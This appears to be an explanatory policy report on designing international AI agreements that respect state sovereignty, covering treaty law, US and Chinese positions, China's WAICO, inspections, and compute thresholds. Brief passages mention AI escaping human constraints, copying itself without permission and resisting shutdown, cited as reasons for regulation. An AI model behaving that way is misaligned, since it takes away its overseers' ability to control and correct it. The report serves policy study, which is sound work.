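# Sovereignty-respecting designs for international AI cooperation

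## What does it mean for an AI agreement to respect sovereignty?

Under a sovereignty-respecting AI agreement, states limit dangerous AI development while each keeps control of its own laws, territory and secrets. Advanced AI carries catastrophic risk, the danger of very large harm that crosses borders. For example, people could lose control of an AI system, or someone could use one to make a biological weapon. A country that regulates only its own companies remains exposed to risks from AI developed elsewhere. Yet some of the governments whose cooperation matters most refuse to put AI under an international authority, including the United States, which is home to many of the leading developers and has been vocal in its refusal.

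*International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (Hathaway, 2008) divides sovereignty into four properties: a state has authority to govern, no other authority ranks above it, no outsider can impose duties on it, and it governs a defined territory. Freedom from outside duties causes most of the friction with international law, because treaties create duties to outsiders.

States usually reconcile sovereignty with binding rules through consent. No world legislature can impose a rule on an unwilling country, so states make most of their binding rules by treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A state can sometimes consent by signature alone, but important treaties normally also require ratification, the formal act by which a state tells the others that it accepts the text as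 binding. Domestic law decides who may give that consent. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A state that has consented to a treaty in force is a party to it and must perform it in good faith, and it may not use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A country that has not consented to an AI treaty is not bound by it, so it can train any AI system it likes without breaching the treaty.

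Verification is how parties learn whether the others are keeping the agreement, through declarations, satellite images, sensors or visits. Enforcement means penalizing violators, and it is mostly left to the other parties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains that international law lets an injured state suspend its own matching concessions, cut off aid or take reprisals, within limits of proportionality. The UN Security Council has occasionally gone further, as when it imposed inspections and weapons destruction on Iraq, but the United States and China can each veto such measures against themselves.

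### Sovereignty costs

Political scientists use the term "sovereignty cost" for what a state gives up by joining an agreement. In a 2000 article on hard and soft law, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal ranked these costs from low to high. The lowest are "simple differences in outcome on particular issues" (quoted by Hathaway), where the state does something it would not otherwise have done. The costs are higher when the state loses authority over a whole area of decisions. They are highest when the intrusion is deeper, for instance when an international body gives orders directly to a country's companies.

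Hathaway finds this definition too broad, because under it every treaty that changes anything reduces sovereignty. She prefers to define a loss of sovereignty more narrowly, as a reduction in the state's autonomy, and thinks an agreement that gives no authority to an international body will rarely cause one. In her view, even handing over authority takes away less sovereignty than critics suppose, because the state agreed to it and can usually take the authority back. But she acknowledges that real problems can arise if the officials who ratify the agreement are not the ones who make domestic law, a later government wants something else, the body stretches its mandate, or a weak state consented under pressure.

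Her argument works well against people who think treaties as such offend sovereignty, but it fits AI less well. A flat ban on training models above a certain size, with no international body involved, would barely reduce sovereignty by her measure, yet a government that expects AI to determine its economic and military rank would call the ban an enormous concession. Inspectors who walk through a data centre also reduce a state's secrecy, even if they cannot give orders. For AI, it is more useful to define a sovereignty cost broadly, as whatever a state loses in freedom of decision, control of its territory or secrecy.

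The size of that loss depends partly on how states design the treaty. Abbott, Snidal and colleagues sort international rules along three dimensions. Obligation is how legally binding a rule is. Precision is how exactly it specifies the required conduct. Delegation is how much authority states give third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret the rules, apply them and perhaps add to them. Each dimension can vary independently of the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, was moderately precise but expressly not legally binding. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was binding, but its language was mostly general and it had no independent institution behind it.

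For AI, the interesting combination is high obligation and high precision with low delegation. Abbott and colleagues rate both the US–Soviet arms control treaties and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-destroying chemicals, this way. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted exact numerical limits on their most important weapons without giving an outside body much authority over them. So a government that refuses an international authority may still accept firm rules.

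Low delegation does make precision more important. Where no court or agency has the last word, the states whose conduct a vague rule is supposed to govern end up interpreting it themselves, and a duty to "develop AI responsibly" would come to mean whatever each party was already doing. (The three dimensions describe the legal form of a rule. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave out how demanding it is and whether anybody obeys it.)

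### What the rules would restrain

An AI agreement could cover the training of very large models, the chips and data centres needed to train them, some lines of research, and some uses, such as letting an AI system control nuclear weapons. Training is the easiest of these to write an exact rule about, because it consists of arithmetic operations that can be counted. They are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the format computers use for fractions. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP used to train a model above which the rules apply.

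Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 10²⁶, operations (FLOP). If a treaty set its threshold there, and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run at the threshold would occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months. It would need a large building with a large power supply, which other states have some chance of noticing. New research ideas and most uses of AI leave no such physical evidence. Computation is only an approximate measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to get the same abilities from fewer operations.

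### Five ways to lower the cost

The easiest way for an agreement to preserve sovereignty is to limit its scope. One confined to catastrophic risks leaves a government free to set its own policy on copyright, privacy, jobs and political speech, where most of its domestic disputes over AI will be.

Duties can also be optional. Under the United Nations' convention on treaty law, a state may enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters a provision for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. Soft wording can have a similar effect. For example, the UN climate convention asks parties to act on emissions only after considering their own national priorities and circumstances.

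Whether an agreement respects sovereignty also depends on who applies the rules. Under national implementation, the parties agree on a standard and each applies it through its own law and regulator, so no foreign official instructs a domestic company.

Verification can likewise stay with the parties. In reciprocal verification, they check one another with equal rights and equal access. The alternative is an international inspectorate, a standing body with its own staff and a legal right to inspect. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Whether reciprocal verification intrudes less on sovereignty is debatable, since a state may be less willing to admit a rival's engineer than a neutral one.

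The last choice is how easily a party can leave. Abbott and colleagues note that most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, and that decision is the party's alone. In Hathaway's view, a state remains meaningfully free of outside control because it can revoke its commitment.

In terms of the three dimensions, optional duties and easy exit reduce obligation, while national implementation and verification by the parties reduce delegation. A narrower scope affects neither and only reduces what the agreement covers. None of the five requires vaguer rules, so a designer can make all five concessions and still specify exact numbers in the agreement.

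Two imagined treaties show what the choices add up to. Both aim to stop anyone from secretly training a dangerously capable model.

| Choice | Agency treaty | Light treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All advanced AI, commercial and military | Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and a short list of catastrophic hazards |
| Duties | The same for every party; the agency can tighten them by majority vote | A small compulsory core, with further duties in separate agreements that states may join or ignore |
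| Implementation | The agency licenses developers directly | Each state licenses its own developers under a shared standard |
| Verification | Agency inspectors may enter any data centre at short notice | Parties exchange declarations and visit one another's declared sites |
| Exit | Only with the consent of the other parties | At will, on six months' notice |

Suppose a company in one member country begins a forbidden training run at a secret site. Under the agency treaty, inspectors who suspect a violation can enter the site, and the agency can order the company to stop even if its government objects. Under the light treaty, another party has to find the site with its own intelligence services, raise the matter with the company's government, and wait for that government's regulator to act against what may be a national champion. If the regulator does nothing, the other parties can retaliate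 or abandon their own limits. This process could easily take longer than the run itself, which lasts about three months. But the agency treaty requires every party to let foreigners into its most valuable buildings and to obey rules it may have voted against.

### Who wants which

The clearest call for the lighter kind of agreement has come from the United States. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation to the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said there (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people, that bureaucracy and central control would hold the technology back, and that powers taken in the name of safety could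 end up serving tyranny. He defined real AI sovereignty as a country owning and using the best technology available, which he took to be American. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that he would not stifle its growth, as Xinhua reported in *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The remark about growth is a problem for designers of light treaties, who can address fears of foreign authority but have a much weaker answer to a government that does not want to slow down. Still, the United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) took as a hint that Washington may support voluntary, nonbinding cooperation.

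Others want an international agency. At the same summit, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and suggested a coordinating body similar to the IAEA, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals, some of which go much further. Turchin and colleagues imagine a UN-backed control agency that would, by their own description, amount to a world government for the single purpose of containing AI. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy want a global watchdog with legal power to intercept and halt unlawful artificial general intelligence projects. The campaign group PauseAI would require an international agency to approve each new training run above a certain size, and Nindler would, in extreme cases, back enforcement with military force under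 the Security Council. China, the other leading developer, is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but all of these proposals would need Washington to accept what Kratsios rejected.

A strong argument for a treaty that demands little of states is that an agency the United States never joins cannot restrain American companies, whatever its formal powers. But the features that make such a treaty easy to accept may also make it easy to break. A narrow scope leaves dangerous work just outside the treaty's limits, and optional duties attract states that were going to behave anyway. A national regulator may go easy on a company its government is counting on. Parties that see only declared sites will miss undeclared ones, and a right to leave is most tempting when a state thinks it is about to pull ahead.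 Rivals can foresee these problems and may quietly keep their own programmes going in case the agreement fails. States could even comply perfectly with such a treaty because it lacks depth, political scientists' term for how far an agreement moves states from what they would have done without it.

The arms control treaties and the Montreal Protocol offer some hope, since they set exact, binding limits while delegating little authority. But a party to a missile treaty that caught the other side cheating still had its own missiles. With AI, a violator might gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed, and a treaty that delegates little authority has no agency to step in. The other parties would need to detect the violation early enough to respond, and to control something the violator could not do without.

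## What do China and the Global South mean by sovereignty over AI?

China's government talks about sovereignty over AI at least as much as Washington does, but it reaches a different conclusion. Kratsios treated the need for local rules as a reason to reject global governance. Beijing insists that each country should write its own AI laws, but it also supports an international AI institution within the United Nations. These positions are compatible because, under its doctrine, China objects mainly to rules that a few powerful states or companies make for everyone else, and much less to rules that governments negotiate as equals.

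### From the internet to AI

The doctrine predates the current worry about AI. In June 2010 the Chinese government published a white paper, *The Internet in China*, which placed the internet inside the country's territory "under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty". Foreigners and foreign companies in China therefore had to obey Chinese law online, including bans on content that the authorities thought subversive or harmful to national unity. This doctrine ruled out the idea, popular among early internet users, that states have no authority over cyberspace, and it allowed the government as much domestic control as it liked. The white paper also said that all countries had an equal right to help manage the internet's basic resources, such as domain names, which an American non-profit corporation then ran under a contract with the US government.

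Xi Jinping gave the best-known statement of what scholars call cyber-sovereignty in December 2015, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He said that countries should respect one another's right to "independently choose their own path of cyber development", along with their own regulation and internet policies. He also said that no country should pursue "cyber hegemony" or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Under this doctrine, outsiders should not press a government to unblock websites or adopt another country's rules on speech. The doctrine allows treaties, and Xi called for international rules, so long as states wrote them together and no single country or small group decided for the rest.

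Xi applied these ideas to AI in October 2023 with the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China (2025) submitted again to a UN commission on science and technology two years later. It opens by warning that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee and that governing it concerns the fate of all humanity. It says that those who supply AI to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws", so an American chatbot sold in China would have to follow Chinese content rules, and a Chinese one sold in Brazil would have to follow Brazilian rules. It also says that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have "equal rights to develop and use AI". Finally, it opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which plainly describes the American export controls on advanced chips.

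The same document calls for AI to stay under human control, for tests graded by level of risk, and for talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. All of this is compatible with a treaty that limits dangerous training runs, but the way such a treaty is enforced could conflict with the initiative. If the United States alone decided that China had broken an agreement and cut off its chip supply, Beijing would call this the coercion that the initiative condemns. A penalty already written into the treaty would be easier to reconcile with the doctrine, because China would have consented to it.

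The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, lists respect for sovereignty among its principles, alongside safety and development. It proposes shared risk assessment, testing systems and the exchange of information about threats. National agencies can do this work themselves and then compare results. The plan does not propose a body with power over national regulators.

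By June 2026 the emphasis had moved further towards the distribution of power between states. On 17 June the Chinese government presented a white paper titled *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the government was also preparing a new AI organization at the time and inviting all parties to join. The phrase "more just and equitable" is a complaint about who holds the votes and the technology. It rules out a permanent division into countries that set AI rules and countries that follow them, but it sets no particular limit on what the rules may require.

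### Does the doctrine only protect censorship?

Critics answer that the language of cyber-sovereignty serves to turn a government's power over its own citizens into a right that foreigners must respect. In their view, this sovereignty belongs to the state, and the people it censors never consented to it. The Chinese government blocks foreign news and social media, and its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Freedom House, an American organization that monitors civil liberties, has for years ranked China at or near the bottom for internet freedom.

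Chinese officials reply that the UN Charter protects every member's domestic affairs, that all countries restrict some speech, and that Western governments also object to foreign control over their own information systems. This reply is right about treaty law, under which a government's consent binds the state whether or not its citizens like the government. But it is a poor answer about human rights, because states have also accepted international duties towards their own people, and a government cannot cancel those duties by calling the matter internal.

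An agreement confined to catastrophic risk avoids most of this dispute, because it leaves the regulation of speech to each government. But censorship can still make violations of such an agreement harder to detect. In a country with a free press, an engineer who knows about a forbidden training run can go to a journalist or a court. Where the state controls both, other parties lose that source of warning and have to rely more on formal verification.

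### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built an institution on these principles. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and Xi presented it to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that November. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will be based. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

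Eight more countries followed at the end of the month: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman counted 38 founding members and said that China had been the first to ratify (曹 and 孙, Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). So almost four months after the ceremony, no other signatory had ratified, and the spokesman still described the organization as under preparation.

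China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, describes its structure in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. Any state may join, and the agreement commits the organization to respecting national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity".

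The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's planned work is mostly development aid and trade promotion. Its priorities are to provide training, joint research and technology cooperation for developing countries, to match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, and to support UN programmes. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), which brings together the telecoms authorities of post-Soviet states, also lists common technical standards, interoperable systems and support for open-source AI among the organization's functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

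A report by the state broadcaster CCTV, reprinted in 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), lists the contents of the agreement as purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. Neither this report nor SESEC mentions any limit on AI development, inspections or penalties. The CCTV report also assures governments that membership will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development or affect their cooperation with outsiders. This wording leaves a small opening, since a member could later argue that some constraint had become necessary. For now, members give up almost no sovereignty by joining, but they also commit to very little, since they could keep every promise described in these accounts and still train whatever AI they like.

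The organization could still contribute to restraint. Its Council can create working groups, including one on dangerous capabilities, and comparing safety tests across borders requires common technical standards. But standards also give influence to whoever writes them. SESEC points out that most members have limited technical capacity, and leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) places the organization within a US–Chinese contest to set the world's norms for AI. A country that joins to protect its independence might end up with Chinese cloud services and testing methods that it has little ability to change. Open-source models reduce this risk somewhat for countries that have their own machines to run them on.

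China speaks for many developing countries on AI, but certainly not for all of them. The first 37 members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) cover nearly half of the world's land and population, by a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites. *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from CEIAS, a Central European institute of Asian studies, describes the original signatories as countries of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, although they included Russia, Belarus and Serbia. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates were not among the 37, though all three belong with China to the BRICS group of large emerging economies. India is also a member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security body, but its name is missing from a declaration on AI by that organization's leaders.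 Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists the nine states in whose name the leaders issued the declaration, and all nine have joined WAICO.

### Non-interference, a say and access

Governments in the Global South often use "sovereignty" for several different complaints, and an AI agreement can address one while making another worse.

The oldest complaint is about interference. In 1954, China and India signed a joint agreement that included the principle of non-interference, under which states stay out of one another's domestic affairs. The principle became a central demand of countries that had recently escaped colonial rule. Applied to AI, it means that no foreign government or agency should dictate how a country regulates speech, policing or its own companies. This complaint is the easiest for designers to address, because an agreement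 with a narrow scope and national implementation already avoids most such interference.

A government can be free of interference and still have no say in the rules. Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, then asked all other countries to sign. The treaty might leave Kenya's domestic law almost unchanged, but Kenya would be accepting a limit it had no part in choosing, set at a level that suited two countries that had already trained their models. Many developing countries have long made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to all other parties.

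The UN tried to answer this complaint with its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first international AI forum where all 193 UN members met with companies, researchers and civil society. At a discussion among policy specialists later that month, more than one participant saw it as the first genuine chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. Ten days after the dialogue, UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated in Shanghai the principle that "every nation needs a seat at the table." The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and as a forum for discussion it gives nobody a vote on binding rules.

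Access to AI depends on material resources, which neither non-interference nor a vote provides. A country can write its own laws and sit on every committee, and still have no chips, no electricity for a data centre and few engineers. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which presented its first report in Geneva, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving roughly 10% for everyone else. The panel also argued that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how the technology develops, as well as from unequal access to it. This is one reason people easily merge complaints about access with complaints about influence. A state that cannot train or test a large model has difficulty judging a proposal to restrict one.

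The consultations before the Geneva meeting suggest that access comes first for many governments. The organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The ranking doesn't show how much governments care about their second choice, and a state with no advanced AI developer gives up little by accepting limits on such developers. Still, it suggests that many governments will be less interested in a treaty that only imposes limits than in one that also offers them benefits.

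Developing countries make similar complaints in their own statements. The South Centre (2026), a think tank that developing countries set up in Geneva, told the dialogue that AI governance needs financing and measurable progress, and that capacity-building is the key to using AI for development. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy treats AI mainly as a means of development, to be adapted to African languages, data and needs. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, condemned technological monopolies at its 2023 Havana summit. BRICS leaders, meeting in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, raised all the complaints in one statement, which asked for UN-centred governance, room for national regulation and fair access to the technology.

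The New Delhi Declaration, from India's February 2026 AI summit, focuses on access to AI. It takes note of a voluntary charter for spreading basic AI resources more widely, subject to each country's laws. Signatories give up very little sovereignty under that wording, which helps explain why the United States endorsed the declaration. The wording also does not commit rich countries to supply any chips.

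States that want access have reason to take it from whoever offers it. Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement in July, and its president praised China's leadership there. A few weeks earlier, it had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The assurance that WAICO does not affect cooperation with third parties allows it to do both. Such countries are open to offers and not permanently committed to either side, which is encouraging for anyone designing a restraint treaty. But two rival suppliers may compete for partners by asking less and less of them, so whether restraint can be exchanged for access depends on trade as well as sovereignty.

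### Would China accept limits and inspectors?

A doctrine that allows binding rules is of little use unless the government sees a danger that requires them. Official Chinese language about the dangers of AI has become stronger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

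The Qiushi essay is not binding, and China's AI industry has kept growing while officials talked about safety. Still, the party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to its own members, and Beijing could accept limits on training runs to address this kind of danger without giving up the principle of non-interference. If an AI system in one country can escape control and harm people in another, the first country's training runs are no longer a purely internal affair.

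Verification seems harder, but China has accepted international inspections in other fields, so the common claim that a government so attached to sovereignty will never let foreigners check its data centres is too general. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors have since visited Chinese chemical plants, including commercial ones, and sites where the Japanese army abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. China also lets the IAEA inspect some civilian nuclear facilities, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require this of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. In 2002 it became the first of the five to bring into force an additional protocol that gives the agency more information and access. It has also repeatedly backed new talks on binding verification for the Biological Weapons Convention, an idea the United States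 abandoned in 2001.

China has also resisted a good deal of international oversight. When it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared that states must not abuse challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice on another's territory, to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. In the negotiations on the 1996 nuclear test ban, Chinese diplomats opposed inspections triggered by national technical means, a state's own intelligence methods such as satellites, and wanted a high voting threshold for approving any inspection. The final text requires approval from 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. China signed that treaty but, like the United States, has never ratified it. In 2021 Chinese health officials rejected a World Health Organization plan for a second study of the origins of Covid-19, which included audits of laboratories in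 Wuhan. China has also refused to join American and Russian talks on nuclear limits, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

China has tended to accept inspection where a treaty applied the same procedures to many states and specified in advance what inspectors could look at. It has resisted where a rival's intelligence could trigger an inspection, where the mandate was open-ended, or where openness might expose a weaker force. For AI, this suggests that China might accept visits to declared data centres under an agreed procedure. Washington would find it much harder to obtain a right to inspect any suspicious building seen by an American satellite, although that is the kind of inspection that would catch a secret training run.

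China may have accepted chemical and nuclear inspections because they put little at risk. Chemical weapons were never central to its security, and it chooses which civilian nuclear facilities to offer the IAEA. A leading AI data centre, by contrast, holds trained models and chip designs of great commercial and military value. China, with a fifth of the United States' computing power, may also fear that inspections would reveal its weaknesses. The United States has similar worries about its own secrets. China's record therefore shows that its sovereignty doctrine does not make verification impossible, but not which inspections it would accept when the stakes are this high. That will depend heavily on what the treaty covers, since a narrow list of dangers gives inspectors fewer reasons to look at anything else.

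## Can a treaty cover only catastrophic AI risks?

A narrow scope appeals to many governments besides China's because it leaves outsiders little reason to interfere in the rest of a country's affairs. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), Daniel Stauffacher of the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva sets out a detailed version of the idea. He thinks governments keep failing because they try to govern AI as a whole, when national systems conflict at only a few points. He would bind states at those points and let them decide the rest.

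His binding core covers two dangers: that people lose control of the most capable AI systems, and that someone uses such a system to do harm by biological, cyber or military means. The core applies only above a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute, paired with "demonstrated capability well beyond the prior state of the art". He adds a second layer of voluntary technical cooperation, in which states share testing methods, report incidents in a common format and accept one another's safety assessments. He expects states to take part because incompatible rules are expensive. A third layer leaves everything else to national discretion, including online content, data, public procurement and industrial policy, so a government could ban chatbots from its schools or subsidize a national model without consulting other states.

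### The precedent from banking

Stauffacher takes this structure from the rules for "global systemically important banks", whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. After the 2008 crisis, two international bodies, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Stability Board, agreed on standards for them. These banks must hold extra capital to absorb losses, accept closer supervision and plan how to wind themselves down if they fail. Every state kept its own supervisor and monetary policy. Regulators identify the banks by their size and by judging how complex they are, how closely they are tied to other banks and how hard they would be to replace. Stauffacher's equivalent test for AI combines a compute threshold with demonstrated capability.

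The banking rules show that rival economies can agree on exact standards for a very small group of firms, the roughly thirty banks on the list. But they are a weaker precedent for a treaty, because the Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force and each country writes them into its own law at its own pace. The reform was also less narrow than Stauffacher suggests, since the same regulators raised capital requirements for all internationally active banks.

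Governments may also have less incentive to restrain AI developers than banks. A failing bank usually hurts its home country first, so the home government has reason to keep it safe, and foreign regulators can refuse it a licence. An AI developer that takes risks may give its government a commercial and military lead while much of the danger falls on other countries. Bank supervisors could also inspect banks' accounts before deciding where to draw the line, whereas no government has similar access to a rival's AI laboratories.

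In March 2023, bank regulation failed in two ways that a treaty covering only catastrophic AI risks might also fail. First, the threshold missed a dangerous bank. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list of global systemically important banks, but when it collapsed, US authorities invoked an exception for systemic risk and protected all its depositors. Second, a national government set aside the agreed procedure in an emergency. Credit Suisse was on the list and had a wind-down plan, but when it came close to failing days later, the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS instead of using the plan. Central banks could contain both problems with money, but there might be no such remedy for an AI system that had escaped human control.

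### Where three proposals draw the line

Two texts from 2025 differ on what a treaty should forbid. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold. Any developer above it, civilian or military, would have to let public auditors test the model during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused.

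The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, proposes red lines, or bans on uses and behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It sets no compute threshold. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. The organizers endorse no particular list, but their examples include AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction, AI that copies itself without human permission, and AI that people cannot shut down. They also include social scoring, chatbots that pose as humans, and sexual images of children.

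| | Stauffacher | Scholefield and colleagues | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agreement restrains | Loss of control and biological, cyber or military misuse, in systems above 10²⁶–10²⁷ FLOP with exceptional capability | Development above a compute threshold, if auditors find the risk unacceptable | Listed uses and behaviours, whatever the size of the model |
| Who decides | The UN's scientific panel reviews the threshold; nobody is named to judge individual models | Safety institutes set the threshold and judge each model | Governments agree the list, national regulators license and punish, and an independent body verifies |
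| What stays national | Deployment, content, data, procurement and industrial policy | Models below the threshold, and the enforcement of pauses | Whatever is off the list |

Stauffacher covers the fewest systems but never specifies whether a developer above his threshold needs a licence, must only report, or has to stop. Scholefield and colleagues state the duty clearly but give the institutes wide discretion. An "unacceptable" risk can come from loss of control, malicious use or any other malfunction. Their review counts unreliability and bias as malfunctions, so a hostile institute could find grounds against almost any model.

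The red lines leave ordinary training alone, but a ban on mass surveillance would interfere with domestic policing, which China's doctrine reserves to the state. The organizers report that the same six areas, including mass manipulation and children's safety, came up at every workshop they held, so people who try to list unacceptable uses of AI evidently include more than catastrophic ones.

The campaign wanted an agreement in operation by the end of 2026. On 24 November of that year, UN Secretary-General Guterres was still asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

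### How a compute threshold ages

A treaty threshold set in FLOP becomes less accurate as developers find better algorithms and data. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. For example, if efficiency triples annually, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, in three years. A developer could then build a model the treaty was meant to cover with less than 4% of the permitted computation.

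The tripling is an older figure. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about three from the falling prices of open models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two and fifty. This is his personal judgement, not an official Epoch figure, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". But Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an index of its work on the subject, lists no newer estimate of the rate.

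The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The last column uses the chips from the earlier example, 30,000 of which took a little over three months to complete a training run of that size.

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed in two years | FLOP needed in three years | Chips for the same run time in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (Ho's low end) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,750 |
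| 3× (older estimate) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 30 |
| 50× (Ho's high end) | 4 × 10²² | 8 × 10²⁰ | less than 1 |

If the computing needed for the run falls threefold each year, the run will still need a machine room with a noticeable power supply after three years. If it falls tenfold each year, the run will fit into about four servers by then, and a treaty that relies on spotting large buildings will no longer work. Faster chips would shrink the hardware further.

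Extrapolations from the bottom rows deserve little confidence. Ho suspects that much of the measured gain comes from a few innovations that help more in larger runs. In one experiment he cites, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Because such gains appear as developers build bigger models, they may do less to reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability.

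Other evidence points towards faster ageing. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the compute later developers need to match an existing level of capability may fall by a factor of 60 each year. This is the relevant rate for a treaty. Developers can catch up through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. A rule that counts only the compute used to train the small model would leave out the larger model from which it gained its abilities.

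A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is already within Stauffacher's range. If this growth continues, a threshold that now covers a few exceptional models will soon cover ordinary commercial ones, while dangerous models fall below it.

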